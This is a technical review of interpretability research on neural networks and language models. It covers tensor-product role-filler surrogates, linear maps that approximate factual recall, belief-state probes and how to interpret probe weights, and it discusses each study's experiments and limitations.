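McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks on four tasks. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the left and right ends of the list. The substitution accuracies, averaged over five networks per task, were:

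| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Which schemes succeed depends on the task. Counting positions from the right works better for reversal, while interleaving requires counting from both directions. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, so a bag of words does almost as well as any other scheme.

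The method also failed in some cases. The researchers had expected a network that reads lists in both directions to use bidirectional roles, but none of their schemes fitted it well. That network copied only 83% of lists correctly, so it may never have learned a reliable code. They then tried four published sentence encoders, and a bag of words approximated these nearly as well as the ordered schemes on most measures. It fell short mainly on judging whether one sentence follows from another. For SPINN, an encoder that processes sentences as trees, a classifier gave the surrogate's vectors the same label as the real ones 76% of the time with tree positions as roles, compared with 58% with a bag of words.

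### Learned roles

A poor fit may only mean that the researcher guessed the wrong roles. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, showed this on SCAN, a task that translates commands such as "jump opposite left" into actions (turn left, turn left, jump). Their recurrent network translated 98.47% of test commands correctly. The best hand-designed role scheme, Wickelroles, reached a substitution accuracy of 44%, and none of the others reached 11%. Soulos and colleagues then trained a second network, together with the surrogate, to assign roles from a set of 50 unlabelled ones, and substitution accuracy rose to 94.83%. This version could blend several roles for one word, but accuracy was still 92.44% when they allowed only one role per word and refitted the surrogate.

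The role-assigning network is nonlinear and uses other words in the command, so it may be doing some of the encoder's work when it chooses roles. Soulos and colleagues partly addressed this concern by writing explicit rules for the roles, which exactly predicted the roles of 98.7% of the test commands. For example, one role occurs only with the word "and", and another always goes to the last word before "after". When these rules replace the role-assigning network, a person can follow every step from the command to the vector.

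Even with learned roles, the squared error for most of the sentence encoders was of the same order as with a bag of words. Soulos and colleagues found no evidence of compositional structure in these encoders.

### Six hundred fits on letter tasks

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) extended the method from recurrent networks to other designs and eventually to large language models. They began with networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of one to six letters. For each task they trained ten networks of each of four designs and fitted five role schemes to every network, for 600 fits in total.

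The designs were a simple feedforward network, a recurrent network, a transformer (the design behind most language models) and a "bottleneck" transformer. An ordinary transformer has a separate vector for each letter, so each vector needs to hold only that letter and its position. The bottleneck version encodes the whole list in a single vector, so it better tests how a transformer combines information.

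Bidirectional roles gave an average substitution accuracy above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and design, and 0.973 in the other, the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists. Wickelroles did worse in every combination despite having 729 roles to the bidirectional scheme's 21, so a larger number of roles does not explain the accuracy. But each filler and role vector had 20 entries, nearly as many as there were letters (26) and bidirectional roles. Sharing these vectors across letter-position pairs therefore restricted the fit only slightly, and the results mainly show that the pairs' contributions are additive.

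These results do not show that the networks use bidirectional roles, because a richer scheme can fit a simpler code. If a network records only positions from the left, a bidirectional surrogate can match it perfectly by giving the same vector to every role with the same position from the left. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this. They could have simplified the surrogate until its accuracy fell, but they chose not to because their hypothesis was only that some tensor product representation fits. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means that a scheme's good fit does not establish that the network uses that scheme. The fit also does not show how the network binds fillers to roles, because the other major proposals for doing this with vectors are special cases of the same formula.

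### Full stops in seven language models

At every layer, a language model computes a vector for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). McCoy and colleagues hypothesized that the vector for a full stop encodes the sentence before it. They tested this at five layers in each of seven models with public weights, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The texts were lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and sentences with more varied grammar.

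The substitution test needs a decoder, but language models have no part that turns a full stop's vector back into a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues trained a separate transformer to do this. Given the real vectors, the decoder reproduced every simple sentence word for word, and typically did the same for more than 85% of the lists and more than half of the complex sentences. They then gave it the surrogate's vectors without retraining it. With suitable roles, it still reproduced every simple sentence and did about as well on the lists as before.

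On complex sentences, the reader was more accurate with the surrogate than with the real vectors, often by a wide margin. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.96. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the real vectors follow a role-filler code imprecisely, that the reader learns to rely on this code, and that the surrogate is a cleaner copy of it. They see this as support for limitivism, the view that neural networks approach symbolic systems but never fully become them.

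This explanation is plausible, but as with the ideal words for CLIP, higher accuracy does not mean that the surrogate is more faithful. On at least a quarter of the sentences, the reader succeeded with the surrogate's vector and failed with the real one. The surrogate also starts from the complete list of words and positions, so its vector can contain a word that the real vector has lost. The 0.96 is therefore weak evidence of how much of the sentence the language model keeps at the full stop, and the reader's 0.71 on the real vectors is a better guide.

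For their recurrent networks, Zhang and McCoy report an average R² of 0.9385 and a substitution accuracy of 99.97%, so the decoders were almost always right without the other 6% of the variance. For three language models' representations of the full stop, they report only that R² exceeded 0.60. All their sentences followed the template "the actor will see the chef", and only the subject, verb and object changed. Any variance the surrogate missed must therefore come from imperfect fitting or from interactions between those three words.

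Language models also have a few very large activations that matter little to their behaviour, so McCoy and colleagues rescaled all activations to the same spread before fitting.

Bidirectional positions, which encode word order, also fit the complex sentences better than roles taken from a grammatical analysis, even when the researchers trained new readers to write out the sentence's grammatical structure instead of its words. All these results show that a newly trained reader can use the surrogate's vectors, but a larger objection is that the language model itself might not use the structure that the reader relies on. McCoy and colleagues raise this objection and designed their next experiment to answer it.

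### Replacing what GPT-OSS reads

In this experiment GPT-OSS took the place of the separate reader. McCoy and colleagues gave it six tasks:

- solve an arithmetic problem such as 7 + −6 * 3
- choose the conclusion that follows from two premises
- predict the result of a short piece of Python code
- put a sentence into the passive
- put a sentence into the present tense
- turn a sentence into a yes-or-no question

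They kept the original vectors for the fixed instructions and worked examples. For the rest of the prompt, which changed from problem to problem, they replaced every token's vector at all 25 layers with the surrogate's. GPT-OSS then generated its answer from these vectors. They studied only one model because the experiments took more than 3,000 GPU hours.

The same role scheme worked best for all six tasks. It treats each token's vector as a sum over that token and all the earlier ones, and each role combines the position of the token being encoded with the position of the token whose vector it is. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, within the verb's vector". The positions are specific to the task, such as "second element of list y" for code. With this scheme, average accuracy on every task was within 2.36 percentage points of the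 unaltered model's, and the gap was largest in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector encoded only its own token did worse, which suggests that the vectors combine information from several tokens.

This largely answers the objection about the separate reader, since GPT-OSS itself produced the answers. It is weaker evidence that the surrogate preserves the model's behaviour in detail. Unaltered, GPT-OSS solved only 76% of the logic problems, and a surrogate could match that accuracy while solving a different set of problems. The researchers also wrote the rules that assign the task-specific roles. In arithmetic, a digit's role records whether it is negative and which operators have appeared so far. The auxiliary variables therefore contain some of the analysis of the problem before the fit begins.

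### Constituent surgery

Because each pair contributes its own vector, one can try to edit a single pair and leave the others alone. Soulos and colleagues introduced this test in 2019 and called it constituent surgery. To turn "jump opposite left" into "jump around left", they subtracted the surrogate's vector for "opposite" in its role from the network's real vector and added the one for "around" in the same role. The decoder then usually produced the actions for the new command, even after several such edits in a row. For a list, the prediction is

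h(QMZ) − v(Z, 3rd) + v(U, 3rd) ≈ h(QMU)

where h is the network's real vector. Surgery complements the substitution test. Substitution throws away everything that the surrogate fails to explain, whereas surgery keeps it and tests only the difference between two pairs. The fit also never uses the network's response to an edit, unlike methods that train directions on the outcomes of interventions.

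McCoy and colleagues achieved near-perfect accuracy with such edits in the letter networks that use a single vector. In GPT-OSS, they tried 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, with 100 examples of each. An edit succeeded if the model answered as though the input had changed. In −2 + 3 * −4, for instance, replacing 3 with 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. The average accuracy over all 31 kinds was 0.903. Some of the edits they describe in detail did better than that:

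| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change an element of a list in Python code | 0.99 |
| Change which function the code calls | 0.95 |
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |
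| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 0.958 |

Moving an adjective means changing its role and keeping its filler. After such an edit to the representation of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", GPT-OSS should respond as if the economists were polite. Such edits might work by changing a word's position in the sentence but not its grammatical role, so McCoy and colleagues tested this possibility on the passive and present-tense tasks. Edits based on the sentence's structure worked well, while those based only on word order mostly failed.

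They also repeated the surgery on only the vectors of the words being changed. Replacing a word still worked almost as well, but accuracy dropped substantially when they changed a word's role. This suggests that a word's identity is encoded mostly in its own vector, while its role is also encoded in the vectors of other tokens.

Zhang and McCoy obtained a similar result with activation patching, in which researchers copy a vector from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. They used the surrogate to calculate this vector by swapping one subject for another, instead of running the model on a second sentence. They compared the effects of the two methods at every layer and token position in three language models, and the correlation was above 0.999 in each model.

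### Pairs the surrogate has never seen

None of these tests shows that fillers and roles have separate vectors. A network could store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items, and a surrogate with large enough filler and role vectors could reproduce both. The surrogate for lists of nouns was large enough to do this. Its filler vectors had 300 entries each for a vocabulary of 300 nouns, and its role vectors had 100 entries each for only 12 roles.

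McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs when fitting the surrogate. In the letter tasks, for example, the surrogate's training data never had C in third place, although the target network's did. If the network stores each pair as an unrelated item, the surrogate can't infer the vector for a missing pair from the others. If the network instead combines a vector for C with a vector for third place, the surrogate can learn both from other lists and combine them.

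They compared the results with a generous baseline in which letters in familiar positions are always placed correctly and the rest fill the gaps at random. Suppose the list is AMCDQW and the surrogate has never seen A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. There are 3! = 6 ways to arrange those three letters, so the expected accuracy is 1/6. With n unseen letter-position pairs, it is 1/n!. The baseline is therefore 100% when only one pair is unseen, so only lists with two or more unseen pairs can provide evidence of binding.

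For lists with several unseen pairs, average accuracy was well above this baseline for every combination of letter task and network design except the transformer on the interleaving task, though some results varied widely between runs. It was also well above the baseline for the full stops of all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. As a check, the researchers built networks whose codes they knew. The surrogate generalised to new pairs when the code combined fillers with roles, but not otherwise.

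McCoy and colleagues found that adding a penalty on the surrogate's weights helped it generalise in this way. This makes sense for a surrogate with room to give every pair its own vector, since it can fit well without sharing parts between pairs. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) found weaker generalisation with probes in *A Bag of Concepts?*. Their probes could read who did what to whom from the last token of a sentence with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy in three language models, but scored below chance on new pairs of words, a failure the researchers attribute to the probing setup.

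The surrogate may generalise even if the network does not. Earlier research found that networks often fail on familiar words in unfamiliar positions. A network trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject may make mistakes when the word appears as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce an orderly code only for the combinations that occur in the training data. If so, their surrogate could predict the vectors for all of those combinations, including the ones withheld from the fit, even if the network failed on combinations absent from its training data.

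### How the vectors come about

McCoy and colleagues do not claim that any network computes a tensor product. They compare their work to describing the structure of a finished feather rather than studying how feathers grow. A recurrent network builds its vector one letter at a time through nonlinear steps, while the surrogate computes nearly the same vector with a single sum. The surrogate can therefore pass both substitution and intervention tests without being mechanistically faithful to the encoder.

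The surrogate also does not describe how the model computes its answer after the substitution. In the arithmetic task, each term of the sum depends on a single digit and its role, so no term contains the product of two digits. GPT-OSS must still do the multiplication as it generates the answer.

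## Factual relations approximated by one linear map

In the GPT-OSS experiments, the surrogate supplied the vectors and the model computed the answer from them. A linear surrogate can also approximate that computation. When a language model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", it computes the next word from its vector for the name through many nonlinear layers. For some kinds of fact, multiplying the subject's vector by one matrix and adding one constant vector can replace those layers and usually produces the same word.

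Such a fact has a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet). In 2001, Paccanaro and Hinton proposed representing each relation as a matrix that turns the subject's vector into the object's, which they called a linear relational embedding. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for similar maps inside ordinary language models. For each relation, their surrogate is

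o ≈ βWs + b

Here, s is the model's vector at the last token of the subject, taken from a middle layer, and o is the final-layer vector from which the model picks the next token. The matrix W and the constant b are fixed for each relation, so the same pair has to work for every musician. The number β is a correction.

### Reading the map off the model's derivatives

In GPT-J, the six-billion-weight model that Hernandez and colleagues used most, W has almost 17 million entries. They obtained it without a regression:

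1. Run the model on eight subjects of the relation. Each prompt first lists the other seven facts, to show the model what kind of answer to give.
2. For each subject, compute the Jacobian J. This table of derivatives records how fast every entry of o changes with every entry of s.
3. Let W be the average of the eight Jacobians, and let b be the average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ, where F(sᵢ) is the model's real output vector for subject i.
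4. Multiply W by β, which is the same for all relations in a model. For GPT-J it is 2.25.

A Jacobian gives the best straight-line approximation near one subject, so averaging only helps if roughly the same line works for the others. (Olah's transcoders also involved derivatives, but as a training target.)

The last step is necessary because the slopes at the subjects are too shallow. Suppose s and o are single numbers and F(s) = tanh(s), an S-shaped curve. The slope is 0.42 at both s = −1 and s = 1, so W = 0.42 and b = 0. The map predicts that o rises by 0.84 between the two subjects, but o actually rises by 1.52 because the curve is steeper in the middle. Setting β to 1.81 makes the map exact at both points. For the four relations that Hernandez and colleagues report in GPT-J, the actual change between two subjects was about 2.5 to 4.3 times what W predicted. They attribute the mismatch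 to layer normalisation, which rescales vectors and so discards their length.

### Faithfulness and causality

One of the two scores Hernandez and colleagues defined is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the linear map and the model rank the same token first. The score is based on only the first token of the object.

Causality is the success rate of an edit. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they took the output vector o′ of a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and ran the map backwards to find the change in s that should produce it:

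Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only the directions W passes on strongly. An exact inverse would fail because it would mostly amplify noise in the many directions that W shrinks almost to zero. The edit succeeds if the model, given s + Δs, ranks the new object first.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested 47 relations, keeping only the facts that the model got right. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half the relations and averaged 59% in GPT-J. It was about 93% for adjective superlatives and 84% for capital cities. For company CEOs, no linear method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J named 69 CEOs correctly. An ordinary regression on the same eight examples did worse than the averaged Jacobians. This isn't surprising, because eight pairs of vectors barely constrain a map with 4,096 inputs, whereas each Jacobian contains a slope for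 every input.

Causality averaged 0.81 and was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. The edit test is lenient, which helps explain why the map controls the model better than it predicts it. With β included, the map implies an edit less than half as large as the one the researchers made. They enlarged it because larger edits worked better, so the test checks the direction of the change more than its size. For each relation, they also chose the layer and the number of directions in W⁺ that gave the best causality.

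The edits did about as well as replacing s with the other subject's real vector. This is good evidence that the directions in W carry the answer from the subject to the output. It is weaker evidence of how the later layers use those directions, because those layers run as usual during the test.

### One name for several scores

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) redefines "faithfulness", counting an answer only if it matches the true object. By this standard, maps made with the Jacobian method averaged 0.41 in GPT-J. These maps may be no worse than the original ones, because GPT-J gets only about half of the dataset's 11,089 facts right. Unless those errors are left out, a perfect copy of GPT-J would lose a point for each of them. Conversely, maps trained on true answers can gain points by correcting the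 model, as the ideal words did for CLIP on one dataset.

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted their maps by ridge regression on three quarters of each relation's facts. Their main score is the gain in cosine similarity to the object's vector, but they also report agreement with the model. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) returned to Jacobians and tested whether the maps gave the model's own answer, even where that answer was wrong. They chose the layer and β for each relation on the same subjects they used for scoring, which inflates the scores. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) predicted the vector that the model's output layer assigns to the true answer.

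| Source | Where the map comes from | Correct answer | Score | Always giving one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | Jacobians | Model's (where also true) | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Christ and colleagues | Jacobians | True | 0.41 | – |
| Christ and colleagues, 79 relations | Training on true answers | True | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Lu and colleagues | Ridge regression | Model's (where also true) | 0.53–0.56 | 0.20 |
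| Rohweder and colleagues | Jacobians | Model's | 0.65 | – |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Training on true answers | True | 0.53–0.55 | 0.14–0.18 |

The rows also differ in their models and relations, so the ranking means little. Rows scored only against the true answer measure how well a subject's vector predicts a fact, as a probe does, so only the other rows measure fidelity to a model.

Another alternative is to compare whole probability distributions over the next token, without using Jacobians or single answers. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) did this in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They found that linearity varies between models and layers, and that rephrasing the relation affects it to different degrees. Hernandez and colleagues had found that phrasing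 made little difference for the four relations they checked. For example, four ways of asking for a capital gave scores between 0.84 and 0.87.

### Default answers

A map can score well by giving the same answer for every subject. If most of the athletes in a dataset play football, answering "football" every time is correct for most of them. The last column of the table gives the score of such a constant guess. For Hernandez and colleagues, it is the score of b alone, with β set to 0. The other entries are majority baselines, which always give the relation's most common answer.

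Lu and colleagues warn that default answers can inflate faithfulness scores. In their four models, always giving the majority answer would match the model's output about 20% of the time, while their maps matched it 53% to 56% of the time. Default answers could therefore account for over a third of the maps' score, but the maps clearly do more than repeat them.

Average scores can hide worse cases. When Rohweder and colleagues asked the model OLMo-3-7B which university people had attended, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map gets full credit for matching that token. The relations for presidents' birth and election years both scored 1.00 at first. The model splits a year into a space followed by digits, so the score measured only whether the map matched the space. After the researchers moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79.

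### Maps that work for other relations

If a map describes its relation, it should fail on other relations. Christ and colleagues tested this by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and recording how often the answer was right. Most maps did best on their own relation, but many also worked on others, with several scores above 0.7.

To study these overlaps, they built a larger set of 79 relations. The maps from a city, a landmark or a typical first name to its country were partly interchangeable, and so were the maps for antonyms of adjectives and nouns. Another group contained relations whose answer appears in the question, such as the mathematician a theorem is named after. They also expected relations about age to form a group, but these had nothing in common. The map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "tallest" starts with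 the same token as "tall".

Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "country of X", rather than specific relations. The country results support this better than the gender results do. Maps for the stereotypical gender of an occupation, a degree subject and a character trait scored around 0.65 when tested on one another's subjects, but there are only two possible answers, so always guessing the more common one would get at least half right.

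Christ and colleagues also found that the maps share a lot of structure. They trained a compact network that takes a vector for a relation and produces its matrix. Separate matrices for 47 relations in GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers, but versions of the network with fewer than a million weights scored well above the Jacobian maps.

The network was trained from scratch on true answers, so it is not a compression of the existing maps in the usual sense. The comparison also favours the network, which learned from the whole dataset, while each Jacobian map came from eight examples. On facts left out of training in the larger set, the network beat the majority answer on 49 of the 79 relations, tied on eight and did worse on 22.

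Generalizing to whole relations left out of training was harder still. The network produced good maps only for relations that closely resembled ones in its training data. The exception was arithmetic, where the network scored 0.96 on unseen additions and subtractions after training on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3".

### The constant and the matrix

The map consists of a matrix and a constant b, and how much each contributes depends on the relation. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested the matrix without b. On 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, agreement with GPT-J fell only from 95% to 90%. On other relations, such as facts about the world, it fell from 61% to 40%. They also tested each part on the usual colours of things in a second model, Llama-7b. The matrix alone scored 19%, the subject's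 vector plus b scored 45%, and the full map scored 70%.

Rohweder and colleagues swapped constants and matrices between relations. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia, they combined the constant for "capital" with the matrix for "largest city", and vice versa. They did the same for the sport and playing position of 24 athletes. The table shows how often each combination gave the answer for the relation that the constant came from.

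| Constant from | Own matrix | Matrix of the paired relation | Matrix from a neutral prompt | No matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22 countries) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city (22) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Playing position (24 athletes) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport (24) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

With the constant for "capital", the matrix for "largest city" produced as many capitals as the matrix for "capital" did. So in these examples the constant determines which relation the map computes, and the matrix supplies information about the subject in a form that similar relations can share. This fits the cross-evaluation results. For word forms, however, the map depends mostly on the matrix alone.

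The swap experiment covers only two pairs of relations, and the researchers chose β after looking at results for many of the same subjects. The father and mother relations would have been a better test, because both answers are people's names. But the maps for those relations match the model's output only 7% of the time, which is too inaccurate for a swap.

Lu and colleagues hypothesize that this kind of shared structure also makes it easy for a model to invent an answer. They asked four models questions about things that don't exist, such as which country "Tedoso Hall" is in. Across 15 relations, the models made up answers more often for relations that a linear map fitted better, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. Relations with few possible answers may be easier both to fit and to guess. When the researchers controlled for the effective number of answers, the association remained positive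 but was no longer statistically significant.

### Predicting the fit without the relation

The neutral prompt in the table is "{} is known for", with the subject's name in the gap. Rohweder and colleagues used it to build what they call an entity lens. For a country, the lens averages Jacobians over other countries under this prompt, applies the average to the country's vector, and ranks every token by how strongly the result suggests it. They then checked how high the lens ranked the model's answers to questions about capitals or currencies, although the lens itself uses no such questions.

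Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of each relation's own map. Maps worked best where the answer was already prominent in the subject's vector before any request for it. In six other models the correlation was lower, between 0.43 and 0.69, and in one of them it ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt. In three of the seven models, decoding the subject's vector directly with the model's output layer predicted faithfulness at least as well as the ranking did.

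The number of possible answers matters too. The map for the gender of a name did better than the lens predicted, since there are only two possible answers. The maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs, where almost every subject has a different answer, did worse than predicted. The lens was much poorer at predicting which facts within a relation a map would get right. One reason is that the model may associate a name with something other than the intended subject. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top token was the beginning of "whistleblowing", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its whistleblowing services.

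An earlier experiment also suggests that the maps describe the subject's vector more than the model's output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then start the sentence a third time for the model to finish. GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time. The map for the relation, applied to the vector for "England" in the same prompt, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time. The vector still contained the right city, and the later layers did something the map leaves out.

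### A nonlinear selector that looks linear

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a small transformer can store one fact per relation for each of N subjects by placing the answers side by side in the subject's vector. With R relations, the vector needs 6R·log(N) + 1 entries, so its length grows very slowly with the number of subjects.

Each answer has a code made of ones and minus ones. Suppose that a person's birthplace has the code (1, −1) and their occupation has the code (−1, −1). The subject's vector then contains (1, −1, −1, −1). To pick out the answer, the network applies

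ReLU(v − p) − ReLU(−v − p)

to every entry v, where the penalty p is 0 for the requested relation and at least 2 for the others. If the question is about occupation, both birthplace entries become 0, because subtracting 2 from 1 or −1 leaves a negative number and ReLU turns it into zero. The occupation entries come through unchanged. Adding up the blocks gives (−1, −1), the code for the occupation.

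No single linear map can make this selection for all relations. But once the relation is fixed, the output is one block of the subject's vector, which is a linear function of that vector. The Jacobian would be 1 for the entries in that block and 0 for the rest, so the method of Hernandez and colleagues would give a perfect map for each relation. Each map would correctly locate the answer in the subject's vector but would not represent the nonlinear step that selects it.

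Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks on random facts about 4,096 subjects, and the networks learned similar solutions. Linear maps recovered the answers almost perfectly from the subjects' vectors when the vectors were long enough. The researchers then froze the rest of the network and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded new facts. The network answered many questions about the new facts without retraining, so it had learned to select answers rather than memorise them.

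They also trained networks whose subject vectors stayed random throughout training. These networks could still learn every fact, though they needed longer vectors. Linear maps recovered nothing from their subject vectors. A network can therefore learn a fact without storing it in a form that a linear map can read, and GPT-J may do this with facts about CEOs.

The evidence is weaker for real language models. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted maps to larger sets of facts in five models and found that answers could be read linearly from the subject's vector, most clearly in the middle and later layers. On a separate Wikipedia dataset, the maps predicted the correct first token 53% to 55% of the time, three to four times the majority baseline. These are probing results, and the researchers ran causal tests only in the small networks.

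There is also a theoretical reason not to infer too much about a model's computation from linearity. *All or None* (2024) examines models that assign the same next-token probabilities as each other. As Rohweder and colleagues summarise the result, under suitable conditions a linear relation holds in all such models or in none. The theorem concerns the vectors from which a model directly computes its probabilities, so it doesn't automatically extend to the middle layers. Where it does apply, two models could compute the same probabilities differently, and a linear fit would look equally good in both.

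## Belief states and birth years read out by regression

Two probes can read the same variable from the same activations even though only one of them points along a direction that the network uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, produced such pairs by changing only the regression's penalty on large weights. One network they used was a small transformer trained on letters from a known random process, for which they could calculate the correct output after any intervention. The other was Llama-2-7B, a language model that can complete sentences about when people were born.

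### Beliefs about a hidden state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained the small transformer to predict the output of a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible letter at each step. Their hidden Markov model, Mess3, has three hidden states and three letters. In the version that Emneby and colleagues used, the state stays the same at each step with probability 0.9, and each state emits its own letter with probability 0.85.

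An ideal observer knows these rules but sees only the letters. It calculates the probability of each hidden state, and these three probabilities are its belief state. The belief state starts at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). For each new letter, the observer first allows for the chance that the hidden state has changed. It then multiplies each state's probability by the chance that this state would emit the letter, and rescales the results to add up to 1. After an A, the belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first probability to 0.97, while a B gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

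Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle. The belief states for all possible sequences of letters form an intricate fractal there. Shai and colleagues used ordinary linear regression to predict the belief state b from the 64 activations a in the network's last layer:

b ≈ Wa + c

The predictions reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a regression fitted on 20% of the data still reproduced it on the other 80%. Shuffling the belief states among the inputs made the regression send every input to the centre of the triangle.

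The activations also contained more information than the network needed to predict the next letter. In a second process, some different belief states imply the same probabilities for the next letter. The regression could still tell these states apart, but only when it used the activations of all layers together. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves this second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so a linear code is not inevitable.

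All these results concern what regression can recover from the activations. Shai and colleagues state that they did not directly test whether the network updates beliefs as the ideal observer does.

### Birth years

For Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19", about people born between 1900 and 1999. They fitted probes to the 4,096 activations in layer 8 at the last token of the name. The auxiliary variable was the person's true birth year, rescaled to a variance of 1. They summarised the model's answer as the probability-weighted average of the next digit, which they call the expected decade and which is 2 for someone the model places firmly in the 1920s.

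Heinzerling and Inui had already found in 2024 that edits along some directions change the birth years that Llama-2-7B gives. If editing along a probe's direction has no effect here, the probe has therefore failed to find a direction that works.

### Probe weights and encoding patterns

Researchers often treat a probe's weights as the direction in which a network encodes a variable. Neuroscientists made the same mistake with brain recordings, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). Suppose that one electrode records a signal of interest s plus the heartbeat d, and a second electrode records only the heartbeat:

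x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

The best probe for s is x₁ − x₂, with weights (1, −1). The second electrode doesn't record s, but it gets as much weight as the first because subtracting it cancels the heartbeat. In another of their examples, a channel that carries no information about the classes gets twice the weight of the channel that does. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

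Haufe and colleagues call the probe's weights a filter and the direction in which the signal appears a pattern. For a single variable, the pattern is

pattern = Σw / var(ŝ)

where w is the filter, Σ is the table of covariances between the channels and ŝ is the probe's output. In the heartbeat example this gives (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first channel only. For a least-squares probe, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the variable. An encoding regression on that variable alone gives the same direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) carries the correction over to deep networks and reports that patterns estimate a concept's direction better than a classifier's weights do.

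### Why least squares favours quiet directions

A simple formula shows how far a filter can stray from the pattern. Principal component analysis describes the activations by a new set of directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The coordinates along different directions are uncorrelated, so the regression splits into a separate problem for each direction. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of input j along one direction and fⱼ the variable, both with their averages subtracted. Ridge regression picks the weight w that minimises

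Σⱼ (w·zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σzⱼ² + λ) = Σzⱼfⱼ. Dividing by the number of inputs, n, turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Least squares is the case λ = 0. It divides by the variance alone, so even a tiny covariance can produce a huge weight if the activations hardly vary along the direction. In n random inputs, a direction unrelated to the variable typically has a covariance of σ_v·σ_f/√n by chance, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the activations' coordinate along the direction and of the variable. Its least-squares weight is then about σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as σ_v shrinks. With a penalty (λ > 0), the weight shrinks to zero instead.

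Suppose that the variable has a variance of 1 and that the activations have one loud and one quiet direction:

| Direction | Variance | Covariance with the variable | Least-squares weight | Share of squared weight | Ridge weight (λ/n = 0.1) | Share of squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 4 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.2% | 0.439 | 99.95% |
| Quiet | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 99.8% | 0.010 | 0.05% |

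With 100 inputs, chance alone would typically give the quiet direction a covariance of this size. This covariance adds only 0.01 to the least-squares probe's R² of 0.82, but it almost completely determines the probe's direction.

This matters when someone uses the probe to edit the activations. The smallest edit that raises the least-squares probe's reading by 1 moves the quiet coordinate by 0.1, ten times its standard deviation, and the loud coordinate by only 0.0045. In the data, the loud coordinate rises by 1.8 on average when the variable rises by 1. If the network uses only the loud direction, the edit will barely change the output, even though the probe's reading rises by 1. The corresponding edit for the ridge probe moves the loud coordinate by about 2.3.

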